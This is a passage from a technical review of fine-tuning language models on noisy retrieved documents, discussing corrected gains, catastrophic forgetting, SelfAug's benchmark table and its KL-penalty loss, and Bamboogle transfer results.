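Some of the published gains need correcting. The paper reports a 55% gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents and the extra reward, but the gain calculated from the 11 scores in that row is about 25%. It also gives different untuned scores for both Qwen models elsewhere. The best remedy gained the largest model only 2.4 points with hard distractors.

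Supervised tuning lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and noise. It helped in the earlier studies, but those mostly trained and tested on the same kind of short factual question, with models that had much to learn about the expected answer. Here the models already had extensive reasoning training, and the tests covered many skills. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. That seems likely, but tuning a version on the same problems without distractors would have shown whether the noise contributed to the drop.

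### Losses on other tasks

In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on CRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents. The last column shows results for LoRA with their remedy added.

| Test | Untuned | All weights tuned | LoRA | LoRA with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.9 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
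| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6 | 53.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 79.9 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Another retrieval test (OmniEval) | 66.1 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 83.7 |

The model got better at CRAG but worse at another retrieval test, so training on one set of passages doesn't always transfer to others. The losses also depended on the training data. Tuning all the weights on a different retrieval dataset left the mathematics score unchanged but cut the programming score from 79.9 to 46.3. Huang and colleagues didn't compare clean and noisy passages, so these losses can be attributed only to fine-tuning in general, not to the noise.

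Yoran and colleagues saw a milder version of the transfer problem. They trained a model on two sets of multi-step questions and tested it on Bamboogle, a set of 120 questions it had not been trained on. With the top search result, it scored 64.7, compared with 57.4 for a model trained without passages. But the untuned model scored 68.0 with four worked examples, while the tuned models had only one.

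The SelfAug remedy adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(answer) + α · KL(tuned model, original model)

The KL term measures how far the tuned model's next-token predictions over the *prompt* have moved from the original model's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This lets the model learn new answers while keeping its predictions over the prompt close to the original. The penalty needs no extra training data, and adding it gave a slightly higher CRAG score than LoRA alone. It recovered nearly all of the lost mathematical ability but only a little over half of the lost ability to follow instructions.
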